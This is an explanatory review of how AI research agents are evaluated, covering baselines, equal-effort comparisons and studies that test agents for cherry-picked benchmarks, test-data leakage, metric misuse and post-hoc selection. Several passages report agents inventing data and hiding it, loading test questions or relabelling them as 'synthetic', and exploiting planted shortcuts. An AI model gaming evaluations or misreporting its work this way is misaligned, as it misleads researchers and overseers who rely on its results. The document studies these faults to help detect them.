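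McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original in nine cases, and it beat the machine-learning method in seven. They mostly picked highly cited articles on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The ratings also depend on their judgement, though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, so the baseline is the first thing to check when someone reports a thousandfold speed-up.

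Some deep-learning models predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers switch genes on or off. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven of them, including five large pretrained models, with simple baselines. One test used cells in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 genes in pairs. The models were trained on the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline added the effects of the two single genes and used no data on pairs. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline. For single genes that the models had not seen, none consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average response.

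Miller, Mejia and colleagues replied in a 2025 preprint that the usual error measures were partly at fault, because predictions with no information about the particular gene score well on them. On measures they calibrated to avoid this, deep-learning models did beat uninformative baselines such as the average. This weakens the case that the models had learned nothing, but beating the average is much easier than beating the sum of two measured effects.

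### Published methods as the rival

For an agent that develops a scientific method, an obvious rival is the best method already in print. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, turned 90 papers from Nature-family journals into tasks of this kind. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method, and has four hours to produce predictions. Its result on each dataset becomes a relative gap,

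$$g=\pm\frac{m-m_{\text{published}}}{|m_{\text{published}}|},$$

where $m$ is the agent's score and the sign makes improvements positive. A task's gap is the average over its datasets. The agent matches the published method if $g\ge 0$ and clearly surpasses it if $g>0.1$.

Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models, matched the published method on 47.8% of the tasks and clearly surpassed it on 17.8%. Wang and colleagues also classified how ten of the models succeeded. In 82.7% of the successful runs, the agent succeeded through generic engineering, mostly by turning the scientific question into an ordinary prediction problem. In only 8.3%, the agent used knowledge of the field to reason its way to a different method.

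When $m$ is an error, $g$ is the same as the skill score with the published method as the baseline. But when $m$ is a metric that can't exceed 1, such as AUC, the 10% threshold can be impossible to reach. If the published AUC is 0.95, a perfect agent gets $g=0.05/0.95\approx0.053$, so it can't clearly surpass the paper even though it has removed all the remaining error. On a single dataset, this happens whenever the published score is above about 0.91.

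Other features of the test make it hard to say whether it favors the agents or the original researchers. The agents could submit predictions during a run and see their scores on the test data, so they could select whatever happened to score well. But they had four hours on one graphics processor (GPU), which may be far less than the researchers had. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the source papers and told to copy their methods, it came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on only 30 of the 90 tasks.

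Newer models do better, although the evidence is limited. In *MLExpert* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched nine published methods and clearly surpassed five on a ten-task version of *NatureBench*. With only ten tasks, a 95% interval for the 50% rate of clearly surpassing them runs from roughly 19% to 81%.

Agents did much better when they could start from the published method. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) chose 20 machine-learning benchmarks from 11 scientific fields and first reproduced the best published model on each. They then gave an agent that model's code, eight powerful GPUs and 12 hours to improve it. They hid the test data from the agent because agents had gamed the evaluation on several pilot tasks. On every benchmark, at least one of four agents beat the published best. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 18 of the 20, and its average improvement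 across all 20 was 10.4%. Two benchmarks account for more than half of that average, and the median improvement was 5.6%.

Most of the gains came from routine steps such as changing the learning rate, training for longer or using a larger network. In a task on images of Mars, the agent replaced the published object detector with another standard one, which raised the score for finding volcanic cones from 16.5 to 30.4 out of 100. This is useful work, but it also means that existing methods could do much better than the best published result. Anyone who compares a new detector with the published 16.5 would be using a weak baseline without knowing it.

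A fairer test of a new method would therefore give the old one the same 12 hours of tuning. Extra instructions could also get agents to go beyond routine tuning. When Zhong and colleagues told Opus to read the literature and favour bold ideas, its average improvement rose to 20.1%. On a problem about electricity grids, the agent used the laws of circuits to train the model without labelled answers and to refine its predictions. This cut the error by 91%, compared with 64% before.

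### Equal effort without the agent

An agent's result also needs to be compared with what the same model could achieve with the same search effort but without the agent's loop of planning, feedback and repair. Agents make many attempts and keep the best one, and that alone can produce a gain. A good automatic check can pick the best attempt without an agent.

*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (Voboril and Szeider, August 2026) made this comparison. A constraint model describes a problem, such as scheduling jobs on machines, in a form that a general-purpose solver can work on. The solver can find good answers much faster with one description of a problem than with another. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, received a constraint model and three small training examples. It wrote new versions, repairing those that failed a check, until five had passed, and then chose one. The check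 put each new version's solution into the original model to confirm that the solution broke no rules.

Over 15 problems, with ten runs and ten test examples each, the agent's version found a better solution than the original in 1,028 of 1,500 comparisons (68.5%). That looks like strong evidence for the agent. But Voboril and Szeider also asked the same language model for separate attempts, with no feedback or repair, and used the same tools to check them and choose the best:

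| Method | Test examples improved, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 64 |
| Best of 5 separate attempts | 101 |
| Agent, average of ten runs | 102.8 |
| Best of 10 separate attempts | 110 |
| Best of 20 separate attempts | 106 |
| Best of 20, chosen with the test results | 128 |

The agent's total varies by about 6.4 between runs, so it did no better than five separate attempts. Nearly all of its advantage over one attempt seems to come from having several candidates and a reliable way to check them. The last row isn't a fair comparison, because its candidates were chosen using the test results, but it shows that better selection would help more than additional attempts. Voboril and Szeider expect the agent's repairs to matter more on harder problems, where even 20 attempts might not produce a valid model.

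The original constraint models were also a weak baseline in one respect. Voboril and Szeider left out the standard constraints that stop the solver from exploring equivalent solutions, so that the agent would have room to improve the models. The agent added such constraints in 61 of 150 runs. The 68.5% would therefore probably be lower for models that an expert had already optimised. On the knapsack problem, where the standard formulation leaves little to improve, the agent's versions were no better in any of 100 comparisons.

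Simple search has also performed well against code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly modifies and recombines its earlier programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code evolution system, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. One method asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best. The other generated programs in batches and showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. With $20 per problem, the first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change, but the results give little reason to pay for the more complicated system.

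The prompts and problem formulations that people supplied mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints. With that prompt, the system found its best published result in all three runs, and with a plain prompt it did so in one of three. On another problem, search had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem, and all the methods reached 0.3482. If only one method gets the better prompt or formulation, the comparison measures the contribution of the expert who wrote it.

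The search also has to evaluate its candidates reliably. In another test, the systems designed programs that call a small language model several times to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The search picked programs that had scored well on a small set of questions, and their accuracy fell by more than 10% on the test questions. Some of that fall may be due to harder test questions, but the selected programs also scored lower when Gideoni and colleagues evaluated them again on the original set, so much of their apparent lead had been luck. Asking the small model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which requires no search, did better than all of the selected programs.

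The agent's loop can still be useful. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared set-ups that had the same language model, hardware and 24 hours to build models for data-science competitions. By far the largest gain came from letting the language model read files and run code itself, instead of having it write a script in a chat and receive only error messages. Adding teams of agents or elaborate search rules after that brought no significant improvement. With GLM 5.2, one long session earned a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four specialised systems.

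The long session also earned significantly more medals than running a series of separate sessions and having the program keep the best one. This differs from Voboril and Szeider's result, probably because the tasks are different. A constraint model is one short script that the computer can check in a minute, while a day-long modelling project gives an agent time to reuse its earlier work. The agent was also better at picking its best submission in the long session, probably because it kept the same validation procedure throughout.

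A claim that systems were given equal effort should also state how effort was measured. Brilliantov and colleagues gave each system the same time, but the long session cost about $12 in model charges per run, while one of the other systems cost about $2. Voboril and Szeider matched the number of candidate models, but the agent also used tokens to plan, test and repair them. An expert should ask for the time, money and number of attempts used by each system, because systems that match on one measure can differ greatly on another.

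### Better than random, but poor at ranking

Random choice is a very weak baseline, but it can be the right one for testing judgement. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well agents judge data before they see any results. Each agent had four hours to pick five separate groups of training examples for a small language model and rank them by how much it expected each to improve the model. The agent could inspect the examples and run the model on them, but couldn't train the model. Zhang and colleagues then trained a fresh copy on each group and measured the results.

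On a test of using software tools, random data gave 34.75% accuracy, and the first-ranked groups of all six agents averaged 0.35 to 1.78 percentage points higher. On a test of solving command-line problems, ten agents ranged from 0.55 points worse than random data to 0.99 points better. The scores for random data varied by about one point, so most of these gains are small compared with the noise.

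An agent can beat random data without being able to tell good options from better ones. On the tool-use test, all five of Kimi K3's groups beat random data, and its first choice did so comfortably, averaging 36.29%. But its last choice averaged 36.46%. The agent apparently screened out poor examples, which is useful, but its ranking of the rest carried almost no information.

The first-ranked group was the best in 6 of the 30 command-line runs, the one in five we would expect from ranking the groups at random. On the tool-use test, it was the best in 7 of 18 runs. GPT-6 Astra ranked the best group first in all three of its tool-use runs, but in only one of its three command-line runs.

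All the agents could give plausible reasons for their rankings. Some preferred examples that were difficult for the small model, others preferred easier ones, and the same agent could change its rule between runs. If a laboratory asks an agent which of five experiments to run first, comparing its choice with a randomly chosen experiment would therefore be too easy a test. The laboratory would do better to have the agent rank past experiments whose outcomes it has not seen, then compare that ranking with the real results.

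### When losing to a baseline doesn't matter

Losing to a baseline counts against a claim of better prediction, but prediction isn't always the aim. In the gene study, adding the two genes' separate effects gave the smallest errors, but this baseline assumes that the genes don't influence each other. However accurate it is, a biologist can't use it alone to find pairs that do interact. The deep-learning models would still need a separate test of whether they can find such pairs.

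The aim may also be to explain or estimate something. A hospital might prefer a short formula that its doctors can understand to a model with a slightly higher AUC. Or its researchers might want to estimate how strongly the marker is associated with readmission after allowing for age. That estimate can be sound even if the marker adds nothing to the predictions. In fluid physics, McGreivy and Hakim note that one popular kind of neural network is far slower than standard methods at solving equations forwards, but has had some success working backwards from data to unknown quantities. But an author whose method loses the comparison on prediction can't still present it as a better predictor.

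The equal-effort baseline matters even less to someone who only wants to use the result. If the agent finds a better factory schedule and the solver confirms that the schedule breaks no rules, the factory can use it even if five separate attempts would also have found it. The comparison matters to a laboratory deciding whether to pay for the agent, and to anyone who takes the schedule as evidence of what agents can do.

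### What REFORMS asks authors to report

Ordinary papers omit much of the information needed to judge a baseline. REFORMS, a checklist published in 2024 by 19 researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, is meant to fix this for science that relies on machine learning. Its 32 questions range from the study's design to the limits of its conclusions. Authors have to justify their baselines, state which population their claim is about, and explain how they chose the final model and its settings. They also have to report how uncertain the performance figures are, and argue that no information leaked from the test data and that every input was legitimate to use.

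If the hospital agent answered honestly, it would disclose the comparison with guessing, the 20 runs and the leak between training and test patients. But an agent could also give fluent but wrong answers to all 32 questions, so someone has to check them against the code and the trace.

The checklist predates most research agents and would be more useful for them with a few additions. Gideoni and colleagues recommend disclosing the search setup and the expert knowledge in the prompts. Researchers should also report how many attempts the agent and the baseline each made, what those attempts cost, and the result of the same number of attempts without the agent.

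## Experiments that give agents the chance to use bad methods

A comparison with a good baseline can still mislead if the agent chose the dataset, metric or run that makes its own method look best. Researchers can test whether agents do this by setting a task in which bad methods would give an agent an advantage. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems this way. Agent Laboratory carries out research ideas with or without human help, and The AI Scientist v2 is the successor to the system that Beel and colleagues evaluated. The researchers looked for four faults: favourable choice of benchmarks, leakage, misuse of metrics and post-hoc selection.

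### A task that no model had seen

A language model may score well on a public dataset because its training data included the dataset or a published solution. It may also pick a benchmark because it is famous, which would look the same as picking it because it is easy. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels each row "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, such as exactly three triangles, a red fourth symbol and an even number of squares.

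Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they could set the difficulty, add errors to the labels and change one thing at a time.

### Choosing benchmarks

To test for the first fault, they built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and labeled them with random five-letter codes to hide the order. They shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to choose four datasets. They gave it only the codes and an invented "best earlier score" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

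In the 945 runs where Agent Laboratory made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list 82.4% of the time. Random choice would produce that set once in 4,845 runs. When Luo and colleagues removed the earlier scores, the rate was 79.6%. In that version, the system had only the codes to go on and the order was random, so taking the first four did no harm, but real lists of benchmarks are rarely in random order.

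The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easy datasets when it could see the earlier scores. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 47.1% of its choices with the scores visible and 18.0% without them. The system had to justify its choice partly by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which may have encouraged this preference. But the preference disappeared when the scores were missing, even though the instruction was the same. Only about a third of the system's research plans named any benchmarks, and Luo and colleagues did not run the experiments in those plans.

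### A score that should be impossible

To test for leakage, they flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the items at random, without telling the systems. Suppose a method gives the true answer for a share $a$ of the items, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels are flipped. Its expected accuracy against those labels is

$$a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\varepsilon.$$

The first term counts true answers on intact labels, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to match a flipped label. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a method that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that has learned the rule perfectly scores 80%. No legitimate method can be expected to score higher, because the symbols contain no information about which labels were flipped. With 10,000 test items, chance moves this ceiling by about 0.4 percentage points, so it could easily explain a score of 80.3%, but a score of 90% would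 mean that something had gone wrong.

Luo and colleagues ran each system 20 times and found no case of either one peeking at the test data to improve its score. Two retellings contradict this finding. According to the published summary of Kasirzadeh's 2025 talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, the systems peek at test data during training, and Mo's account lists leakage among the faults found.

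Four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100%, above the ceiling of 70% or 80% that an honest method could be expected to reach. The system had used only part of the supplied data or had generated a new dataset, and the papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither. In one of them, it wrote in its trace that it was making up data to prototype faster. According to Undark (2026), some of the final reports stated that the analysis had used the original dataset.

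Without knowing about the flipped labels, a reader would have had no reason to doubt a score of 100% on a simple puzzle. An expert can often use knowledge of the field to set a similar limit on plausible scores. If two pathologists agree on only 85% of slides, for example, a model that matches one pathologist's labels 98% of the time needs an explanation.

A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out leakage. A method that is right 70% of the time should score 62% when a fifth of the labels are flipped. If a leak raised that to 75%, the score would still be below the 80% ceiling.

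### Two equally good metrics

Testing for misuse of metrics required two metrics with no good reason to prefer either. Luo and colleagues defined both as a weighted accuracy,

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\,[\text{item } i \text{ correct}]}{\sum_i c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of different shapes in row $i$ for one metric and the number of different colours for the other. They then flipped 30% of the labels on the test rows with the most shapes, which lowers the shape metric more, or on those with the most colours, which lowers the colour metric more. A simple model scored 68.0% on shape and 71.5% on colour in the first case, and 66.6% and 61.6% in the second. A system that wanted to look good would report only the higher one.

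Neither system followed that pattern. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether or not it made the results look better. When they listed the colour metric first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. It reported only the colour metric in the other three, all from the setting where colour looked worse. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

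The choice was still arbitrary, and a reader of one paper could not know that a different word order would have produced a different metric. The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and used others instead, such as the F1 score or the training loss. The experiment doesn't show whether those substitutes looked better than the metrics in the instructions.

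### Selecting experiments by test score

Both systems run several experiments and use an internal language model to score them and pick the most promising. A sound procedure would base this choice on training and validation results, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and chose five experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then made a second version with only the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. If the scoring model ignored test scores, it would make the same choices in both versions.

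| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst experiment in the original version, but chose it about half the time when that experiment had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less, and it still picked the top-ranked experiment most often. Each column covers 200 choices, made up of ten repeats of 20 projects. This is somewhat weaker evidence than 200 independent choices, but the effect is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

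This fault doesn't require any intention to cheat. The developers gave the scoring step access to the test results, and it used them. How much this inflates a reported score depends mainly on the size of the test set and the number of attempts. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 80%. The highest score among them would average about 85% on 200 test items, but only about 80.7% on 10,000. These figures assume that the methods make independent errors. Similar methods tend to fail on the same items, which makes the inflation smaller.

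*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for data-science competitions that trains on 80% of the labelled data. A separate program scores the agent's attempts on another 10% and uses the last 10% to pick the final entry. The agent never sees the labels for either part. The final entry is then scored on the competition's own test data. After 72 hours, the agent's entries averaged the 76th percentile of the human leaderboard. A version that made its own data splits and reported its own scores averaged the 56th and had not improved since hour 24.

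Picking the final entry by its score on the last 10% of the data worked barely better than picking it by its score on the data that guided the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame the other version's poor results more on inconsistent scoring, such as lucky splits and evaluation bugs, than on overfitting. The agent kept its lead even though holding back data took away a fifth of its training examples.

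### Finding the faults with and without the trace

A paper that reports the best of 20 runs can be identical word for word to one that reports the only run, so a reader cannot detect the missing 19 runs from the text. Luo and colleagues measured how much the trace and code help. For each fault, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to tell them apart. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the paper, trace and code.

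| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with trace and code | False alarms, with trace and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Detection improved most for leakage. From the paper alone, the detector flagged sound projects more often than leaky ones, but with the code it could check whether test data had entered the training set. With the trace, it found twice as many cases of post-hoc selection with little change in false alarms, though it still missed a third of the cases. The false alarm rate remained highest for benchmark choice, at 42%, perhaps because judging whether a benchmark is representative takes more than a record of what happened.

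Half of these cases were faulty, probably a higher share than among journal submissions. If 10 of every 100 submissions had a fault, a detector with the average rates would flag about 8 of them, along with 27 sound papers. An editor could use it to help decide what to read first, but could not reject a paper just because it was flagged.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the trace helps detect some faults. Natural cases of leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent, so Luo and colleagues planted them. They describe planting leakage by altering the code and the trace but not the paper, which would leave little for a reader of the paper to find. Their printed instructions for detecting post-hoc selection also end with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. That looks like a copying error, and it may have lowered the detector's score. A newer model, or a person,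 might do better with either set of materials.

Luo and colleagues propose that journals and conferences require and audit the full trace and code for any AI-generated paper. The fact that discarded runs appear nowhere else supports this proposal more than the 74% figure does.

### Newer agents

The study tested two systems, now old, on one artificial puzzle. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reused two of that study's tasks, the 20 coded datasets and the flipped labels, among 33 scenarios for seven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 21 runs for each fault, it found no peeking at test data, no selective reporting of metrics and one unacceptable choice of benchmarks. These results are encouraging, but zero cases in 21 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%. A biased choice of benchmarks also passed if the agent acknowledged the issue. None of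 the scenarios tested whether agents select runs by test score, which was the clearest fault in the older systems.

All seven models still invented data when given a file of machine-sensor readings that contained column headings but no rows. Claude's report described 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature and set out a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist. Yang and colleagues then varied the instructions for three scenarios with missing data. When the instructions forbade stopping, agents completed the task with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs and concealed it in 13. Without that rule, they did so in 35 runs but concealed it in only two. Telling an agent never to give up may therefore make it more likely to conceal that it invented data.

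Good behaviour on Luo's leakage test doesn't carry over to every task. Its instructions described the test labels as withheld, which may have discouraged the systems from looking for them. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours and internet access to improve a small language model's score on a public benchmark, and forbade training on the test questions. The agents often restated this rule in their traces, but an AI judge still flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these, in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for none. Some agents loaded the test questions directly. Others copied them into training data labelled "synthetic", and in one case Opus also renamed the functions in the copied problems.

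In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the leak from the hospital example in one of three tasks by putting rows from the same source in both the training and the test data. An agent can score well by looking up a source's earlier values, but this fails on a hidden dataset with new sources. AI judges found that agents exploited this shortcut in 82.5% of runs. The rate was 72.5% in the task where the test data contained near-copies of training rows, and 16.3% in the task where the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50%. The overall rate was 57.1%.

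Whether all of this counts as cheating is debatable, because the basic instructions told agents to get the best score on the visible test data, and looking up a patient's history is legitimate if the model will serve the same patients later. But a warning against these shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell much more than most, from 62.2% to 37.8%. In most of the flagged runs, the agent's trace showed that it had recognised the shortcut. The problem wasn't visible from the score alone, but on the two tasks with real signal, every flagged run did worse on the hidden dataset than on the visible test data.

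Other evidence is more favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the raw model calls and code from two research projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), versions of an agent were selected for higher scores, yet later versions gamed a separate set of programming tasks less often than earlier ones. Telling agents about a held-out test can also help. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents stopped memorising the visible answers after they were given one extra paragraph about the test.

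The results differ so much between models and tasks that a good record for one model or task is weak evidence about another. These experiments mostly concern machine learning, where a hidden test score exposes the fault. The same selection can occur among defensible statistical analyses, where there may be no hidden test score to reveal it.

### The full list of runs and an untouched test set

An expert should ask for a list of every run the agent attempted, including those that crashed and those it dropped. The list should come from the software that ran the code, not from the agent. For each run, it should give the data used, with row counts, the metrics computed, and whether the agent or its scoring step saw the test result. It should also state the rule for choosing the reported run and when that rule was set. Row counts alone would have exposed much of the undisclosed subsampling in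 Luo's experiments.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, lists disclosure of all attempted tests among the steps that current systems most often omit. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) proposes a strict standard for "traceable" research that requires a public history of every file, the complete prompts, and a "supervision log" of what the researcher did without AI. The log matters because people also choose which runs to use, and the agent's trace wouldn't show those choices. Researchers have to plan for this standard at the start of a project because they can't reconstruct a missing history afterwards.

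The second demand is a test set that the agent never touched. *PostTrainBench* shows that telling the agent not to look is not enough, so the data should be kept where the agent cannot reach it. At the hospital, somebody could remove all the stays of 220 of the 1,100 patients before the agent starts. After the agent finishes, a person would freeze its code, run it once on those patients and report the result, whatever it is.

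This would expose a large leak or a lucky choice among the 20 runs, but it couldn't show whether a small difference was real. The 220 patients would have about 400 stays. If 60 of those led to readmission, the AUC would have a standard error of roughly 0.04, too large to confirm an advantage of 0.01 over the existing points score. The hospital would need more patients for that. It would also need new patients if somebody showed the agent the result and let it try again, because the agent's search would then have used the held-back patients.

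## Running the agent on scrambled data

A hospital with only 1,100 patients may have few to spare for an untouched test set. Another check, which doesn't require setting any patients aside, is to shuffle the readmission column and give the same agent the same question again. Laboratory scientists call a test like this, where there is no effect to find, a negative control.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain why such a test matters with a ratio:

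$$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{agent reports an effect}\mid\text{the effect is real})}{P(\text{agent reports an effect}\mid\text{there is no effect})}.$$

A capable agent reports most real effects, so the strength of its evidence usually depends mainly on how often it also reports effects in scrambled data, where there are none. Suppose an agent reports 90% of real effects, and a physician gives a blood marker a 20% chance of being useful. If the agent also reports an effect in 5% of scrambled datasets, its "yes" is 18 times as likely if the marker is useful as if it isn't, and should raise the physician's estimate to about 82%. If it reports an effect in 45% of them, the ratio is 2 and the estimate should rise only to about 33%, however well the report is written.

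The control has to include the whole procedure. If the hospital reports the best of 20 runs on the real data, it should also take the best of 20 on each scrambled copy. Comparing the best real run with a single scrambled run would make the marker look better than it is.

Older agents also raised false alarms on scrambled data. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shuffled columns in a collection of research datasets and set a false-alarm limit of 10%. Two agents that only wrote and ran code exceeded that limit, with rates of 14.5% and 24.8%. On two sets of gene hypotheses, the same agents had rates of 2% or less, so a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of data may not apply to another.

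### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

The main study of this kind, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), combines scrambling with small changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. The idea comes from the framework in *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019), which is built on predictability, computability and stability. Predictability means checking a result against reality, for example by predicting data that the analysis hasn't used. Computability covers the computing itself, including simulations based on the data. Stability means that a conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the data, the cleaning or the model.

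Data cleaning alone can substantially change a model's performance. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) describes a class in which students cleaned the same data on children's head injuries, with guidance from a clinician. Their different choices changed the models' performance about as much as resampling the patients did.

Rewolinski and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published datasets from a benchmark called BLADE, each with a yes-or-no question. For each dataset, they took these steps:

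1. They kept one version intact and scrambled another by shuffling every column independently.
2. They made one of five changes to both versions. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped the names around, or opened the question with a strong statement that the answer was "yes" or that it was "no".
3. They ran the agent 20 times with each change, which gave 100 answers on real data and 100 on scrambled data. An answer of 0 meant a strong "no" and 100 a strong "yes".

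Swapping the column names is the most debatable of the five. The descriptions stayed the same, so an analyst could in principle work out what each column held, but a careful person might reasonably stop and ask which label was wrong.

### Two checks and four outcomes

The Yes check tests whether the average answer on real data is reliably above 50. A program resamples the 100 answers 10,000 times, and the dataset passes if fewer than about 5% of the resampled averages are 50 or lower.

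The Overlap check compares the answers on real and scrambled data. It smooths each set into a density curve and calculates the overlap coefficient, which is the area under the lower of the two curves at each point:

$$\text{OVL}=\int_0^{100}\min\bigl(f_{\text{real}}(x),\,f_{\text{scrambled}}(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

The overlap between the two curves is 0 if they share no area and 1 if they are identical. Two bins are enough for a rough estimate. If 70% of the answers on real data and 5% of those on scrambled data are above 50, the overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each bin, $0.05+0.30=0.35$. Rewolinski and colleagues count any overlap below 0.2 as a pass.

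| | Overlap check passed | Overlap check failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes check passed** | The "yes" is stable and differs from the agent's answers to noise | The "yes" may not come from the data |
| **Yes check failed** | The agent detects something, but not enough for a "yes" | Nothing supports a "yes" |

They first tried the checks on synthetic outcomes with a known amount of signal. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the answers generally became more positive and the overlap shrank, though not on every dataset.

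On the real outcomes, five of the 11 datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. These six show the range:

| Question | Mean answer, scrambled | Mean answer, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned soccer players get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
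| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does children's social learning vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

A single run could give a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets. On the five that failed both checks, the agent's average answer was well below 50, so a "yes" would be a chance result rather than its usual conclusion, but someone who ran the agent only once couldn't tell.

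Failing both checks doesn't show that an effect is absent. One question was whether group size and location influence which group of capuchin monkeys wins a contest. The original study's title reports that location outweighs numbers, but the agent's average answer was 29.9. The checks are designed to catch an unsupported "yes", and they can't show whether the agent missed an effect.

### The mortgage and school datasets

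The mortgage and school datasets had similar average answers, 53.5 and 55.8, and both passed the Yes check. Only the mortgage dataset also passed the overlap check, with an overlap of 0.102 compared with 0.280 for schools, although the school result looked slightly stronger by p-value (0.002 against 0.023).

The four-outcome table's reading of the school result, that the "yes" may not come from the data, seems too strong. On scrambled school data, the answers averaged 17.3 with a standard deviation of 11.1, so the agent rarely mistook noise for an effect. On the real data the standard deviation was 19.9, so many runs must have ended in a "no", and most of the overlap with the scrambled answers probably came from those runs. An expert should check whether the overlap arises because the agent often says "yes" to noise or because it often says "no" to real data. In the first case, its "yes"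 on real data means little. In the second, the next step is to find the choice of controls or model that divides the runs.

The verdicts also depend on an arbitrary threshold. Mortgages would fail the Overlap check if the limit were 0.1 instead of 0.2, and schools would pass if it were 0.3. The midpoint of 50 causes a similar problem, because more runs can make a tiny excess statistically significant. A thousand runs with an average of 51 would probably pass the Yes check, although they would contain no more information about mortgages than the first hundred.

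Data with no effect at all may be the wrong comparison, because a school deciding whether to hire teachers wants to know whether the effect is large enough to justify the cost. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore repeated the checks against data in which the columns explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The soccer and mortgage cases no longer passed both checks, because the agent also tended to answer "yes" when the effect was this small.

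### How an agent finds an effect in noise

Most of the false "yes" answers on scrambled data involved one of two errors. One was misreading statistical significance. Asked whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, the agent found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The p-values were 0.78 and 0.87, which means that differences of this size are common when there is no effect. The agent still called this evidence that children reduce affairs and answered 80. Anyone who knows what a p-value is could catch this error from the report. Misinterpreted p-values were also the most common cause of failure in Huang and colleagues' older system, at 35.9%.

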